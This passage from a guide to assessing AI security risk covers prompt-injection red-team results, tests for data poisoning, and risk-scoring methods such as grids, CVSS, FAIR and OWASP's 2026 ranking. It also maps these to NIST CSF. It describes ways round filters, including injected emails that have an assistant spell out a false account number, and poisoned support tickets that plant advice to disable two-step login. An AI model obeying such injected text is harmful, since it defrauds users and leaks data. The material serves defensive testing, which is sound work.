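In published results too, repeated attempts add less than the simple formula predicts, because some tasks are easy to make an agent do and others nearly always fail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks got through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, in tests without safeguards where the model operated a computer through its screen. Independent attempts would have passed 99% within 25. In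 CAISI's test, making 25 attempts at each of the five tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

Tests that repeat the same text can't measure how real attackers learn. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the wording, and one who can buy the product can practise on his own copy. However, each failed attempt also gives the vendor another chance to notice. To present the risk honestly, an assessment should report the success rate for a single attempt, the rate after a stated number of attempts, and the share of scenarios with at least one success. It should also describe what the attacker could see between attempts.

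### Fixing the weakness and testing again

The owner's first fix is a filter that removes any eight-digit number from the assistant's answers if it doesn't match an account in the customer's accounting system. The testers resend the 20 old emails, ten times each, and every attempt fails.

The vendor could close the finding now, as many would. But the testers know how the filter works, so they write new emails that tell the assistant to spell out the account number in words. This time 22 of 200 attempts succeed, or 11%. The rate is higher than before the fix because the testers have also learned which wording the model tends to follow.

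The owner then replaces the model in this task with ordinary code that looks up and displays the account number. Testers make 400 more attempts, half with old emails and half with new ones, and none succeeds. One tester does get the false number into a summary of the week's email, which the new code doesn't cover. This is a different path and needs its own fix, so it becomes a second finding.

The register should keep the old rating beside the new one, with the date and the test that justified each. It should also record who agreed to the change, since an owner who can lower his own risk rating has a reason to set it too low. The measured rate is only one part of the likelihood rating, which also depends on how often anyone will try the attack. The successful emails become part of the fixed set that the vendor runs before each release, and CSF 2.0 includes an outcome for learning from tests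 in this way.

A fixed set of attacks is useful for catching old problems that return, but it makes a defence look stronger than it is. The vendor has seen every attack in the set, and whoever tunes the filter or retrains the model will continue until those attacks fail. A new product can also look strong against old attacks if its provider used them in training.

CAISI used AgentDojo to measure how much difference new attacks make. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, bank, travel service or Slack chat, and hides an attack in the data the agent reads. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model using some of the workplace tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks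 also worked in the other three settings. Setting tasks aside is good practice for vendors too, because testers may otherwise find wording that works only on the examples they practised on.

The September card for Fable 5.1 contains an even larger change. The security company Gray Swan trained an attacking program called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks, and the rate rose to 90.93% on the same scenarios and the same model. Anthropic says the higher rate exaggerates what a real attacker could do, because Shade was trained on the scenarios used to score it. That is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as a forecast, but it doesn't make the 2.68% more reliable, because the first version of Shade had the same advantage.

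Many defences that looked strong against older attacks fail against attackers who adapt to them. Such a defence may still be worth having. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks the results of an agent's searches and other tools for hidden instructions, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

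A small vendor can't train an attacking program, but it can tell its testers how the defence works and give them a week. It could also offer a prize. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave competitors a reason to keep working after the first success.

### What published tests have found

Public competitions involve far more attackers than a vendor could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large one held that year, in which attack success rates were close to 100% across varied models and uses. Because many people could keep trying, this means that somebody eventually found an attack for almost every target, not that nearly every message worked. Success by anyone is what matters if attackers share what they find.

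CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always more resistant. Attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones, while the reverse was less common. A vendor that collects attacks for its own tests should therefore prefer ones that have beaten a resistant model.

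Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, turned the competition's successful attacks into a benchmark of 2,679 attacks covering 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. They published the software and some of the attacks on open models. To support research on robustness, they also gave participating developers the complete attack data for their own models. Gray Swan ran an updated version, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, for the Fable 5.1 card. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

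Those are impressive figures for Fable 5.1, but the table shows very different results from tests in the same card that used other attackers.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
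| Operating a computer's screen, Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browsing, attacks written against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

The coding rates reflect Opus 4.8, the fallback model, more than Fable 5.1. Against the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier cases, since they didn't set off the classifiers. Customers get whichever model answers, so the combined rate is still the relevant one for a risk register.

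The zero in the last row covers 1,100 attempts. Dividing three by 1,100 gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, but the ten attempts in each scenario probably resembled one another. Dividing by the 110 scenarios instead gives a limit of nearly 3%. The attacks were also a fixed set that testers had developed on an older model.

Headlines can leave out these conditions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on that model in 129 browser scenarios. In the September card, which used 110 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven with safeguards off and in none with them on. The Decoder also gave the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts, whereas the September card gives 4.8%. By then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark and changed how it ran the test, so the model could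 score worse without having changed.

Mistakes in the test can also matter. Gray Swan found that some results in earlier cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had reasoned before answering. A change in a default setting had caused the error. Since specialists can miss this, a vendor should save the actual settings of every test with the results.

Comparing providers is harder still. VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test, OpenAI used an internal test of connected services, and Meta had no such card because it released open models with separate safety tools. Gray Swan's benchmark helps by putting many models through the same attacks, but Anthropic believes some rivals' models may have had extra safeguards during the test. Models that contestants attacked directly also tend to do worse on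 the resulting benchmark, because some attacks fit them closely. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its own comparison.

Companies that sell models benefit from low attack success rates, but companies that sell protection benefit from high ones. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark achieves leading attack success rates on every provider's best models.

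The document assistant's vendor can use published attack success rates to choose a model and to decide which attacks to try first. It shouldn't copy those rates into its risk register as findings, because none of these tests included the vendor's system prompt, fine-tuning or customers' shared folders, any of which could make an attack easier.

### Testing for data poisoning

Red teamers who test a finished product from outside can send it thousands of questions and still miss a backdoor. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the support tickets with a made-up six-digit error code. Testers who tried 10,000 of the million possible codes would have a 1% chance of finding it. If they missed it, they would report 0 successes in 10,000 attempts. The rule of dividing three by the number of attempts would put the true success rate below 0.03%, but this limit applies only to questions like the ones they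 asked, and the attacker will use the code they missed.

Internal tests can do better because the vendor controls the data. The simplest one tests the ticket review. A tester writes 20 false tickets, some of which recommend turning off two-step login, and mixes them into the next batch without telling the reviewers. A colleague who isn't reviewing keeps a list of the false tickets and, before training, removes any the reviewers missed. If the reviewers catch 17 of the 20, their detection rate is 85%, with a Wilson interval of about 64% to 95%. The three they missed are more useful than the percentage because they show which kinds of ticket need another check.

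A second test measures what happens if poison gets through. The vendor fine-tunes a test copy of the model on a batch that contains 40 false tickets about a made-up code, then asks the copy about that code. If it doesn't repeat the bad advice, the vendor can try 100 tickets and then 400. This gives a rough estimate of how many tickets an attacker would need. The engineers also get a model with a known backdoor, which they can use to check whether their comparison with a clean version would have found the problem. Each round costs as much as a normal fine-tuning run, and the test copy must never reach customers.

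The search index is easier to test. The tester emails the test customer a document that contains a false claim and has an employee save it to the shared folder. The tester then asks the assistant about the subject from several accounts. The record should show how many accounts received the false answer and how long the assistant kept giving it after somebody deleted the file. If the assistant still gives the false answer the next day, the index keeps its own copy of the document, and the vendor's instructions for dealing with a poisoned document are incomplete.

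All three tests measure the vendor's defences against a poison the vendor knows about. They can't show that the current model is clean, so the register should record their results as evidence about the controls and list the likelihood of a backdoor in the provider's model as unknown.

### Whether "red teaming" means enough

Critics object that companies use the term "red teaming" for almost anything. Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared published exercises and found that they differed in purpose, what the testers attacked, the test conditions and what the company did with the results. They accept that red teaming is useful but warn that treating it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little to improve safety. The US government hadn't settled the methods by January 2026 either, when CAISI (2026)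 was still asking the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, including their exposure to hijacking and backdoors.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into evaluating the model, testing how the vendor has built it into a product, testing the surrounding systems, and observing how the whole system behaves in use. This division is helpful because many exercises stop at the first part. A team that spends two weeks getting the document assistant to write offensive jokes has tested the model but not the email connector or the shared folders.

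Following a guide doesn't make a test difficult, though. A vendor can complete all four parts and still choose an easy goal, hire inexperienced testers or stop after 20 attempts. Two vendors that follow the same guide may get results of 2% and 40% for similar products because one team had a day and the other had a month. The criticism of the label is therefore justified, and the statement "We conduct regular red teaming" is almost worthless as evidence, whether or not it names a guide.

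This criticism applies much less to a well-recorded finding. The entry about the false account number would be just as informative if the vendor had called the work "adversarial testing" or given it no name, because another tester could use the record to send the same email and see whether the attack still works.

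## Scoring and ranking the risks

The document assistant's vendor knows from its red-team test that one attack succeeded in 7% of attempts, but its board needs a common scale to compare that risk with a possible backdoor or a failed backup. Most vendors use a grid of likelihood and impact, a severity score or an estimate of financial loss, and the choice can change which risk ranks highest.

### Likelihood-by-impact grids

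A grid has a row for each level of likelihood and a column for each level of impact, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. Many assessors copy the one in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), from its 2012 revision:

| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
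| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

For an attack, an assessor who follows the guide judges how likely someone is to try it and how likely an attempt is to do harm, then combines the two into one likelihood.

Grids are quick to fill in, and a board can read one without training. If the whole company uses the same grid, prompt injection can appear beside fire and fraud. A word such as "low" also avoids suggesting precision that the assessor doesn't have.

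Each cell in a likelihood-impact grid covers a wide range, so the grid can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a vendor defines low likelihood as once every one to ten years, moderate likelihood as one to ten times a year, and moderate impact as $10,000 to $100,000. An event that happens 0.9 times a year and costs $90,000 each time has an average annual loss of $81,000, but the grid rates it low. An event that happens 1.1 times a year and costs $11,000 each time has an average annual loss of about $12,000, and the grid rates it moderate.

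Some companies number the likelihood and impact levels from one to five and multiply them. This can rank risks in the wrong order, because each level usually represents about ten times as much as the one below it, while its number is only one higher. A disaster that costs $5 million once in 20 years might score 1 × 5 = 5, while a $2,000 nuisance every month scores 4 × 2 = 8. Yet the disaster costs an average of $250,000 a year, about ten times the nuisance's $24,000.

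Vague words also make ratings inconsistent, since one assessor may write "unlikely" to mean once in three years and another once in fifty. NIST acknowledges in the guide that experts can reach very different results unless the organisation defines each level clearly or gives examples.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, describes many of these faults. Cox argued that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. He also showed that a grid can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is often the case with prompt injection and data poisoning. A vendor that has to use a company-wide grid should define every level as a frequency or a sum of money, and record the figures behind each rating.

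### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes, and a published method turns the answers into a base score. Microsoft gave a score of 9.3 to EchoLeak, the flaw that let a single email extract data from Copilot.

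CVSS scores are easier to compare between companies than ratings from home-made grids because everyone answers the same questions. But FIRST stresses that the base score measures severity rather than risk, since it leaves out how often attacks will happen. EchoLeak scored 9.3 although Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. FIRST provides further questions about known attacks and the customer's own systems, but many published scores don't include them.

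CVSS is also a poor fit for the two attacks in this assessment. An injection that works 7% of the time can get the same score as one that works 70% of the time, because CVSS rates difficulty in only a few broad categories. For poisoning, CVSS scores a flaw that somebody has found, but the vendor is mainly unsure whether its model contains a backdoor at all.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for traits of AI agents, such as how independently they act, which tools they control and whether they keep a memory. An assistant that can send email would score higher than one that only saves drafts, even if the same injection works on both. AIVSS is one of nine frameworks to which OWASP maps its own list of risks, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security company Invicti. Adjusting for agents' traits makes AIVSS better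 than CVSS for deciding which of an agent's flaws to fix first. However, it gives no yearly frequency, so a board can't use it to compare an injection flaw with other kinds of risk, such as a flood.

### Estimates in money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses a risk as money lost per year. The risk specialist Jack Jones devised the method, and The Open Group, an industry standards body, publishes it. In simplified form:

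expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes an incident × cost per incident

FAIR users normally enter a range for each input. A program picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The vendor gets a spread of possible yearly losses and can see, for example, the loss it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

Assessors can compare an estimate in money directly with the price of a control. Such an estimate also makes disagreements more specific, because a critic has to say which input is wrong. And it reflects the benefit of controls that leave the success rate unchanged. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that restricting a fooled agent to a single record can turn "a breach into a log entry". In the formula, that restriction lowers the cost per incident.

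Multiplying four guesses together gives a number that can be mistaken for a measurement. Rounding it helps a little. For generative AI, the weakest input is usually the number of attempted attacks, since few companies have counted them. A vendor without its own count may be tempted to use a public ranking instead.

### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

The best-known public ranking is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. OWASP's page dates the latest edition 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The cover was first dated 4 August, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology site (Eric, 2026).

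Earlier editions relied on the judgment of practitioners alone. For 2026, OWASP checked that judgment against records of what had gone wrong:

1. Hundreds of practitioners gave their views on which risks matter most, and OWASP treated the result as a vote.
2. OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI.
3. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and sorted it by type of risk. They could sort 6,639 of the records, or 86%. The others had too little detail.
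4. It combined the two results, giving the vote about 75% of the weight and the incidents about 25%.

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that OWASP had enough data to influence the decision. The project's leaders still gave most of the weight to the practitioners' vote because they feared that one noisy year of data could override it. They considered a quarter of the weight enough for the data to move an entry by a tier when the data and the vote were far apart.

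| 2026 rank | Risk | What it covers | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes a model follow an attacker | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of private or confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the job needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Unsafe models, datasets and components from others | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or the model | 4 |
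| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or exhaust a service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong answers that people or programs act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of the system prompt and other hidden text | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the index that a model searches | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software unchecked | 5 |

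Prompt injection came first even though it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. To see how the weights allow this, take a simplified case in which voters and incidents each give a risk up to 100 points. A risk with 100 points from voters and none from incidents scores 0.75 × 100 = 75. A rival with 100 points from incidents would need about 67 from voters to draw level. OWASP's own points may work differently, but under any similar scheme a clear favourite among voters is hard to overtake.

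Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction. Invicti reports that practitioners ranked it near the bottom and that it ranked near the top by incidents, yet it rose only from ninth to seventh. If OWASP had weighted the two equally, misinformation would probably have finished much higher and prompt injection might have lost first place. The order at the top therefore depends a good deal on OWASP's judgment in choosing a 75/25 split.

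### Whether defence hides the incidents

OWASP says few injections are recorded because teams work hard to defend against them, which it calls a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its conclusion that the public count "understates the risk".

If defence has this effect, other well-defended risks should show a similar gap. Companies have spent decades trying to stop leaks of personal data, but Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, describes sensitive information disclosure as the one risk near the top on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. Defence might still hide injection more than leaks, perhaps because breach laws force companies to report leaks, but then reporting rules would be part of the explanation.

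This is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's own statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Attackers eventually broke every leading model in public red-team competitions, which supports his view. If models are falling behind, any successful defence must come from permissions and other limits on what a model can do after an attack fools it. Those limits may be working, but a public database would contain little evidence of attacks that fooled a model and then failed.

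The way OWASP sorted the incidents may explain some of the gap. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with entry points on the outside, mechanisms that worsen an attack in the middle, and the harm at the centre. One attack can pass through all three rings. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker got in by prompt injection and the harm was a leak of confidential data. If a classifier gave such an incident only one label, and its record mostly described the harm, it would count as a leak. Prompt injection would then look rare even if nobody had defended against it.

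The 6,639 records are also a poor count of successful attacks. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in named products, and researchers often report those flaws before any attacker uses them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victim. If a fraudster tricks one company's assistant into showing a false account number, the fraud may lead to a police report or an insurance claim, but it is unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database.

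*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by Mend.io, another security company, argues instead that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while many of the most expensive failures happen without one, because the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. This explains the gap for misinformation better than the gap for injection, but the two are connected. Rankings are relative, so a large number of honest mistakes in the record lowers the rank of every kind of attack.

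Voters may also have reasons to rate attacks highly. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. OWASP (2026) named several security companies among the project's new sponsors in a press release of 2 September. The vote could still be right, and people who handle attacks every day know things that no database contains. But these commercial ties are a reason to want a check on the vote, which OWASP tried to add.

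Good defences probably explain part of the low incident count. But the count could also be low because incidents went unrecorded or because there were few attackers, so Invicti goes too far when it concludes that low counts mean the defences are working. A vendor can check this for its own product by counting the attempts that its filters blocked and those that failed later. Many blocked attempts and few successes would support OWASP's explanation. If the logs show almost no attempts, either few people are attacking the product or the logs aren't recording them. The vendor can find out which by sending test attacks and checking whether they appear in the logs.

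### Why fifth place says little about one product

Data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth because excessive agency moved above it, while supply chain stayed just ahead. The drop doesn't mean that poisoning became less dangerous, since a risk can fall in a ranking without changing.

The rank also depends on how OWASP divided the risks into entries. SC Media, in an article produced with the OWASP project, reports that the supply chain entry includes poisoned or tampered models and training data from third parties, and that the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses includes attacks that poison search results. Much of what a vendor might call poisoning is therefore in the entries ranked fourth and ninth. If OWASP had put it all in one entry, that entry might have ranked higher.

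A planted document is especially hard to classify. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* counted tampering with embedding data as poisoning, as the FINOS catalogue does. In the 2026 edition, the same document might fall under the risk ranked first, fifth or ninth, depending on whether the assessor focuses on the instruction it contains, the data it changes or the index that retrieves it.

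The identifiers also changed between editions. LLM04 was data and model poisoning in 2025 and is supply chain in 2026, so a register that cites "LLM04" without a year is ambiguous. On 12 August, Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, so a vendor could easily have copied the old identifiers after the new edition came out.

The ranking helps check that the vendor hasn't missed a risk and decide which risks to investigate first. It can't supply a likelihood rating, because exposure differs between vendors. A vendor that never fine-tunes a model has no support tickets in its training data to poison, however high data poisoning ranks, while the document assistant's vendor trains twice a year on text from strangers.

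### Ranking the document assistant's two risks

The vendor estimates both risks in money. The injection risk is that the email makes the assistant show a false account number. All the figures are invented for this example.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, across all customers | 20 | The vendor's logs |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 7% | The first red-team test, before any fixes |
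| Chance that later controls fail | 20% | A survey of how customers check new bank details |
| Cost per incident | $150,000 | A large invoice, plus legal and support costs |

20 × 0.07 × 0.20 × $150,000 = $42,000 a year

The inputs must match the test conditions. In the test, an employee always asked about the supplier's invoice after the email arrived, so the 20 attempts should include only emails that the assistant retrieved to answer such a question. Counting every malicious email would overstate the risk. The later controls must also act after the answer appears, as a telephone call to the supplier does. The assistant's filters were on during the test, so the 7% already includes their effect, and counting them again would understate the risk.

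The calculation gives 0.28 incidents a year, or about one every three and a half years. The $42,000 is an average, and no single year will cost that amount. If the attempts were independent, the vendor could expect no incident in about three years out of four and a loss of $150,000 or more in the other.

The test's 95% interval for the success rate is 4.2% to 11.4%, which gives a yearly loss of about $25,000 to $68,000. The testers sent the same 20 emails repeatedly, and allowing for this widens the interval to 2% to 22% and the yearly loss to $12,000 to $132,000.

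The poisoning risk is that a fraudster files support tickets, the vendor trains the assistant on them, and the assistant tells users to turn off two-step login. The vendor estimates the cost at $4 million, since the advice could reach users at every customer and the vendor would have to replace the model. Nobody has measured the probability, so the engineers agree on an estimate of 0.5% a year, which gives an expected loss of 0.005 × $4,000,000 = $20,000 a year. They think the true probability could be ten times lower or higher, so the range is $2,000 to $200,000. This estimate covers only poisoning through support tickets. A backdoor in the provider's model stays in the register as a separate entry with an unknown likelihood.

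| Basis for ranking | Injection | Poisoning | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $42,000 a year | $20,000 a year | Injection |
| High end of the range | $68,000 a year | $200,000 a year | Poisoning |
| Cost of one incident | $150,000 | $4 million | Poisoning |

NIST's grid would not show this disagreement. On the guide's frequency scale, which was written for accidents, an event every three and a half years has a low likelihood and one every 200 years has a very low likelihood. If the vendor counts $150,000 as a moderate impact and $4 million as a very high one, both risks are rated low. Poisoning would still be rated low at the top of its range, a 5% chance each year, or about once in 20 years.

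### Choosing between the central estimate and the bad case

A large company with hundreds of risks has good reason to rank them by the central estimate, because some of its estimates will be too high and others too low, and no single incident will ruin it. But a vendor with $3 million in the bank would survive several wrong payments and not one $4 million incident, so it should give more weight to the bad case.

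Ranking by the bad case has a serious drawback, though. It moves a risk up the list simply because nobody knows much about it, and a manager who wants money for a project can widen the range for the risk it addresses until that risk comes first. A vendor that uses this rule should ask for the reasons behind both ends of every range.

The two ranges in this example also measure different things. The injection range covers only the uncertainty in the success rate, but the other three inputs are rough estimates too. If there were 40 attempts a year and later controls failed 40% of the time, the high end would be 40 × 0.114 × 0.40 × $150,000, or about $274,000, which is more than the high end for poisoning. All three inputs are unlikely to be that high at once, which is why FAIR users run a simulation instead of multiplying the worst values. But the vendor shouldn't present $68,000 as the worst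 case for injection just because it has a formula for the uncertainty in the success rate.

Even the central estimate is less neutral than it looks. The poisoning range extends $180,000 above the central figure and only $18,000 below it, so the average of the possible values is higher than $20,000. Suppose the vendor gives each end of the range a 25% chance and the central figure 50%:

- Poisoning: 0.25 × $2,000 + 0.50 × $20,000 + 0.25 × $200,000 = $60,500
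- Injection: 0.25 × $25,000 + 0.50 × $42,000 + 0.25 × $68,000 = $44,250

Poisoning now ranks first by average as well. If each end of the range has only a 10% chance, injection ranks first again, with an average of about $43,000 compared with $36,000 for poisoning. The order changes when each end has a chance of about 14%, and the engineers have no evidence to show whether the right figure is higher or lower.

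A break-even calculation is easier to discuss. Poisoning has the same expected annual loss as the central estimate for injection when its probability is $42,000 ÷ $4,000,000, or about 1% a year. Instead of defending 0.5%, the engineers only have to say whether successful poisoning of the tickets is more or less likely than once in a hundred years, and why. If they can't answer, the vendor should treat the two risks as tied.

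The order also matters less than it seems because the vendor can work on both risks at once. Suppose that replacing the model with ordinary code for bank details costs $15,000. After that fix, the testers had no successes in 400 attempts, which puts the success rate below roughly 0.75% and the yearly loss on this path below about $4,500. The fix saves at least $37,500 in its first year, or $2.50 for every dollar spent. Suppose also that having staff read the riskiest tickets costs $3,000 a year and halves the chance of poisoning. That saves $10,000 on the central estimate, or $3.30 for every dollar. The vendor should do both, but if it can afford only the cheaper control this quarter, it can start with the tickets even though poisoning has the smaller central estimate.

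### Recording an order that can change

A risk register with only one rating per risk will lose most of this information. The vendor should record enough detail for a reader to recalculate the ranking and disagree with it.

| Field | False account number by email | Poisoned support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate before fixes | $42,000 a year | $20,000 a year |
| Range | $25,000 to $68,000 | $2,000 to $200,000 |
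| What the range covers | The test's success rate only | The yearly probability only |
| Cost of one incident | $150,000 | $4 million |
| Rank by central estimate | 1 | 2 |
| Rank by high end | 2 | 1 |
| Weakest input | Attempts per year | Yearly probability |
| What would change the order | Nine attempts a year or fewer | A probability above about 1% |

The register should also name the rule the vendor used to set priorities and the person who chose it. For example, an entry might read: "We rank risks by central estimate, but treat any risk that could cost more than $2 million in one incident as a top priority. The finance director approved this rule in January, before the teams submitted their estimates." The timing matters because a manager who has already seen the estimates can choose whichever rule puts a favourite project first.

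If the company's board insists on a colour or a one-word rating, the vendor can give one alongside the figures. For poisoning, "low, possibly high" is clumsier than "medium" but more accurate, because "medium" would suggest that the engineers had evidence for a mid-range figure.

After the fix for bank details, the entry for the false account number would fall from $42,000 to less than $4,500 a year. The lower figure doesn't cover the false number in the weekly email summary, so the vendor shouldn't report it as the whole injection risk until it has estimated that path too.

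## Mapping the results to NIST CSF 2.0

The document assistant's vendor has now ranked its risks. Many of its customers organise their security work around CSF 2.0 and want to see the results in that form. The vendor can add a column to its risk register that lists, for each risk, the relevant parts of the framework and the evidence for each part. The mapping doesn't make the product safer by itself, but it often reveals work that nobody has done. As before, the vendor's details and figures are invented.

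### How the framework is organised

The framework's six functions contain 22 categories, which in turn contain 106 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern (GV) | Organisational context, risk strategy, roles, policy, oversight, supply chain | 31 |
| Identify (ID) | Asset management, risk assessment, improvement | 21 |
| Protect (PR) | Identity and access, training, data security, platform security, resilience | 22 |
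| Detect (DE) | Continuous monitoring, analysis of adverse events | 11 |
| Respond (RS) | Incident management, analysis, communication, mitigation | 13 |
| Recover (RC) | Carrying out the recovery plan, communication | 8 |

Each subcategory has a code. In ID.RA-01, for example, ID is the Identify function, RA is its Risk Assessment category and 01 is the subcategory. The numbering has gaps because NIST moved some entries when it replaced version 1.1 in 2024.

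Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as "Vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated, and recorded" (ID.RA-01), and the organisation decides how to achieve it. None of the 106 subcategories names prompt injection or data poisoning, and one attack can relate to several of them. The false account number involves the assistant's permissions, the contract with the model provider and the plan for switching features off, which belong to three different functions. One outcome can also help against many threats. Limiting permissions (PR.AA-05) reduces the damage from an injected email, a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

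The vendor therefore has to take the attack's name from another source. NIST designed the indexes in its new draft taxonomy of attacks for such precise references, so a register could pair an index entry for the attack with CSF codes for the outcomes.

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a useful reference for the outcomes themselves. It goes through the subcategories one by one and describes what AI changes about each.

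### Risk Assessment, one outcome at a time

The Risk Assessment category has ten subcategories, and the vendor's work so far supplies most of them.

| Code | Outcome, in short | What the document assistant's vendor has |
|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-01 | Identify, validate and record vulnerabilities | The dangerous paths on the diagram, and the findings that a second tester reproduced |
| ID.RA-02 | Receive threat intelligence from outside sources | Public catalogues, and the new attacks that it adds to its tests each month |
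| ID.RA-03 | Identify and record internal and external threats | The threat list, with the fraudster who sends email and the one who files tickets |
| ID.RA-04 | Identify and record likelihoods and impacts | Attack success rates, attempts per year and costs per incident |
| ID.RA-05 | Use all of these to understand inherent risk and set priorities | The estimates of yearly loss and the rule for ranking them |
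| ID.RA-06 | Choose, prioritise, plan, track and communicate responses | Treatments, owners and review dates in the register |
| ID.RA-07 | Manage, assess and record changes and exceptions | The list of changes that reopen the assessment |
| ID.RA-08 | Set up a process for handling vulnerability disclosures | Nothing yet |
| ID.RA-09 | Assess the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before use | Only the provider's assurances, because the vendor rents the model |
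| ID.RA-10 | Assess critical suppliers before acquisition | The provider's answers to the vendor's questions |

The evidence for ID.RA-05 is flawed because the outcome calls for inherent risk, and the vendor's $42,000 estimate for the false account number already includes the effect of two controls. The testers left the assistant's filters on, and the formula counted customers' own checks of new bank details. To find the inherent risk, the vendor has to repeat the test with the filters off and leave the customers' checks out of the formula. If 12% of attempts then succeeded, the inherent risk would be 20 × 0.12 × $150,000 = $360,000 a year. With the filters on but without the customers' checks, the risk would be 20 × 0.07 × $150,000 = $210,000 a year. The customers' checks therefore provide most of the protection, and the vendor should tell customers this.

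ID.RA-07 covers exceptions as well as changes. If the vendor can't remove the email connector's unused permission to send messages until a release in March, it should record the delay as an exception with an owner and an end date. For changes, an engineer's opinion that an update is "minor" is poor evidence of its effect. Megas and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to predict what a change to a model will do without making the change and testing the result.

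The gap at ID.RA-08 matters in practice, as Cline took more than five weeks to act on a report of a weakness in its agent. The document assistant's vendor needs a public address for such reports, a deadline for replying and someone who will recognise that an email that manipulates the assistant exposes a security flaw rather than an ordinary wrong answer.

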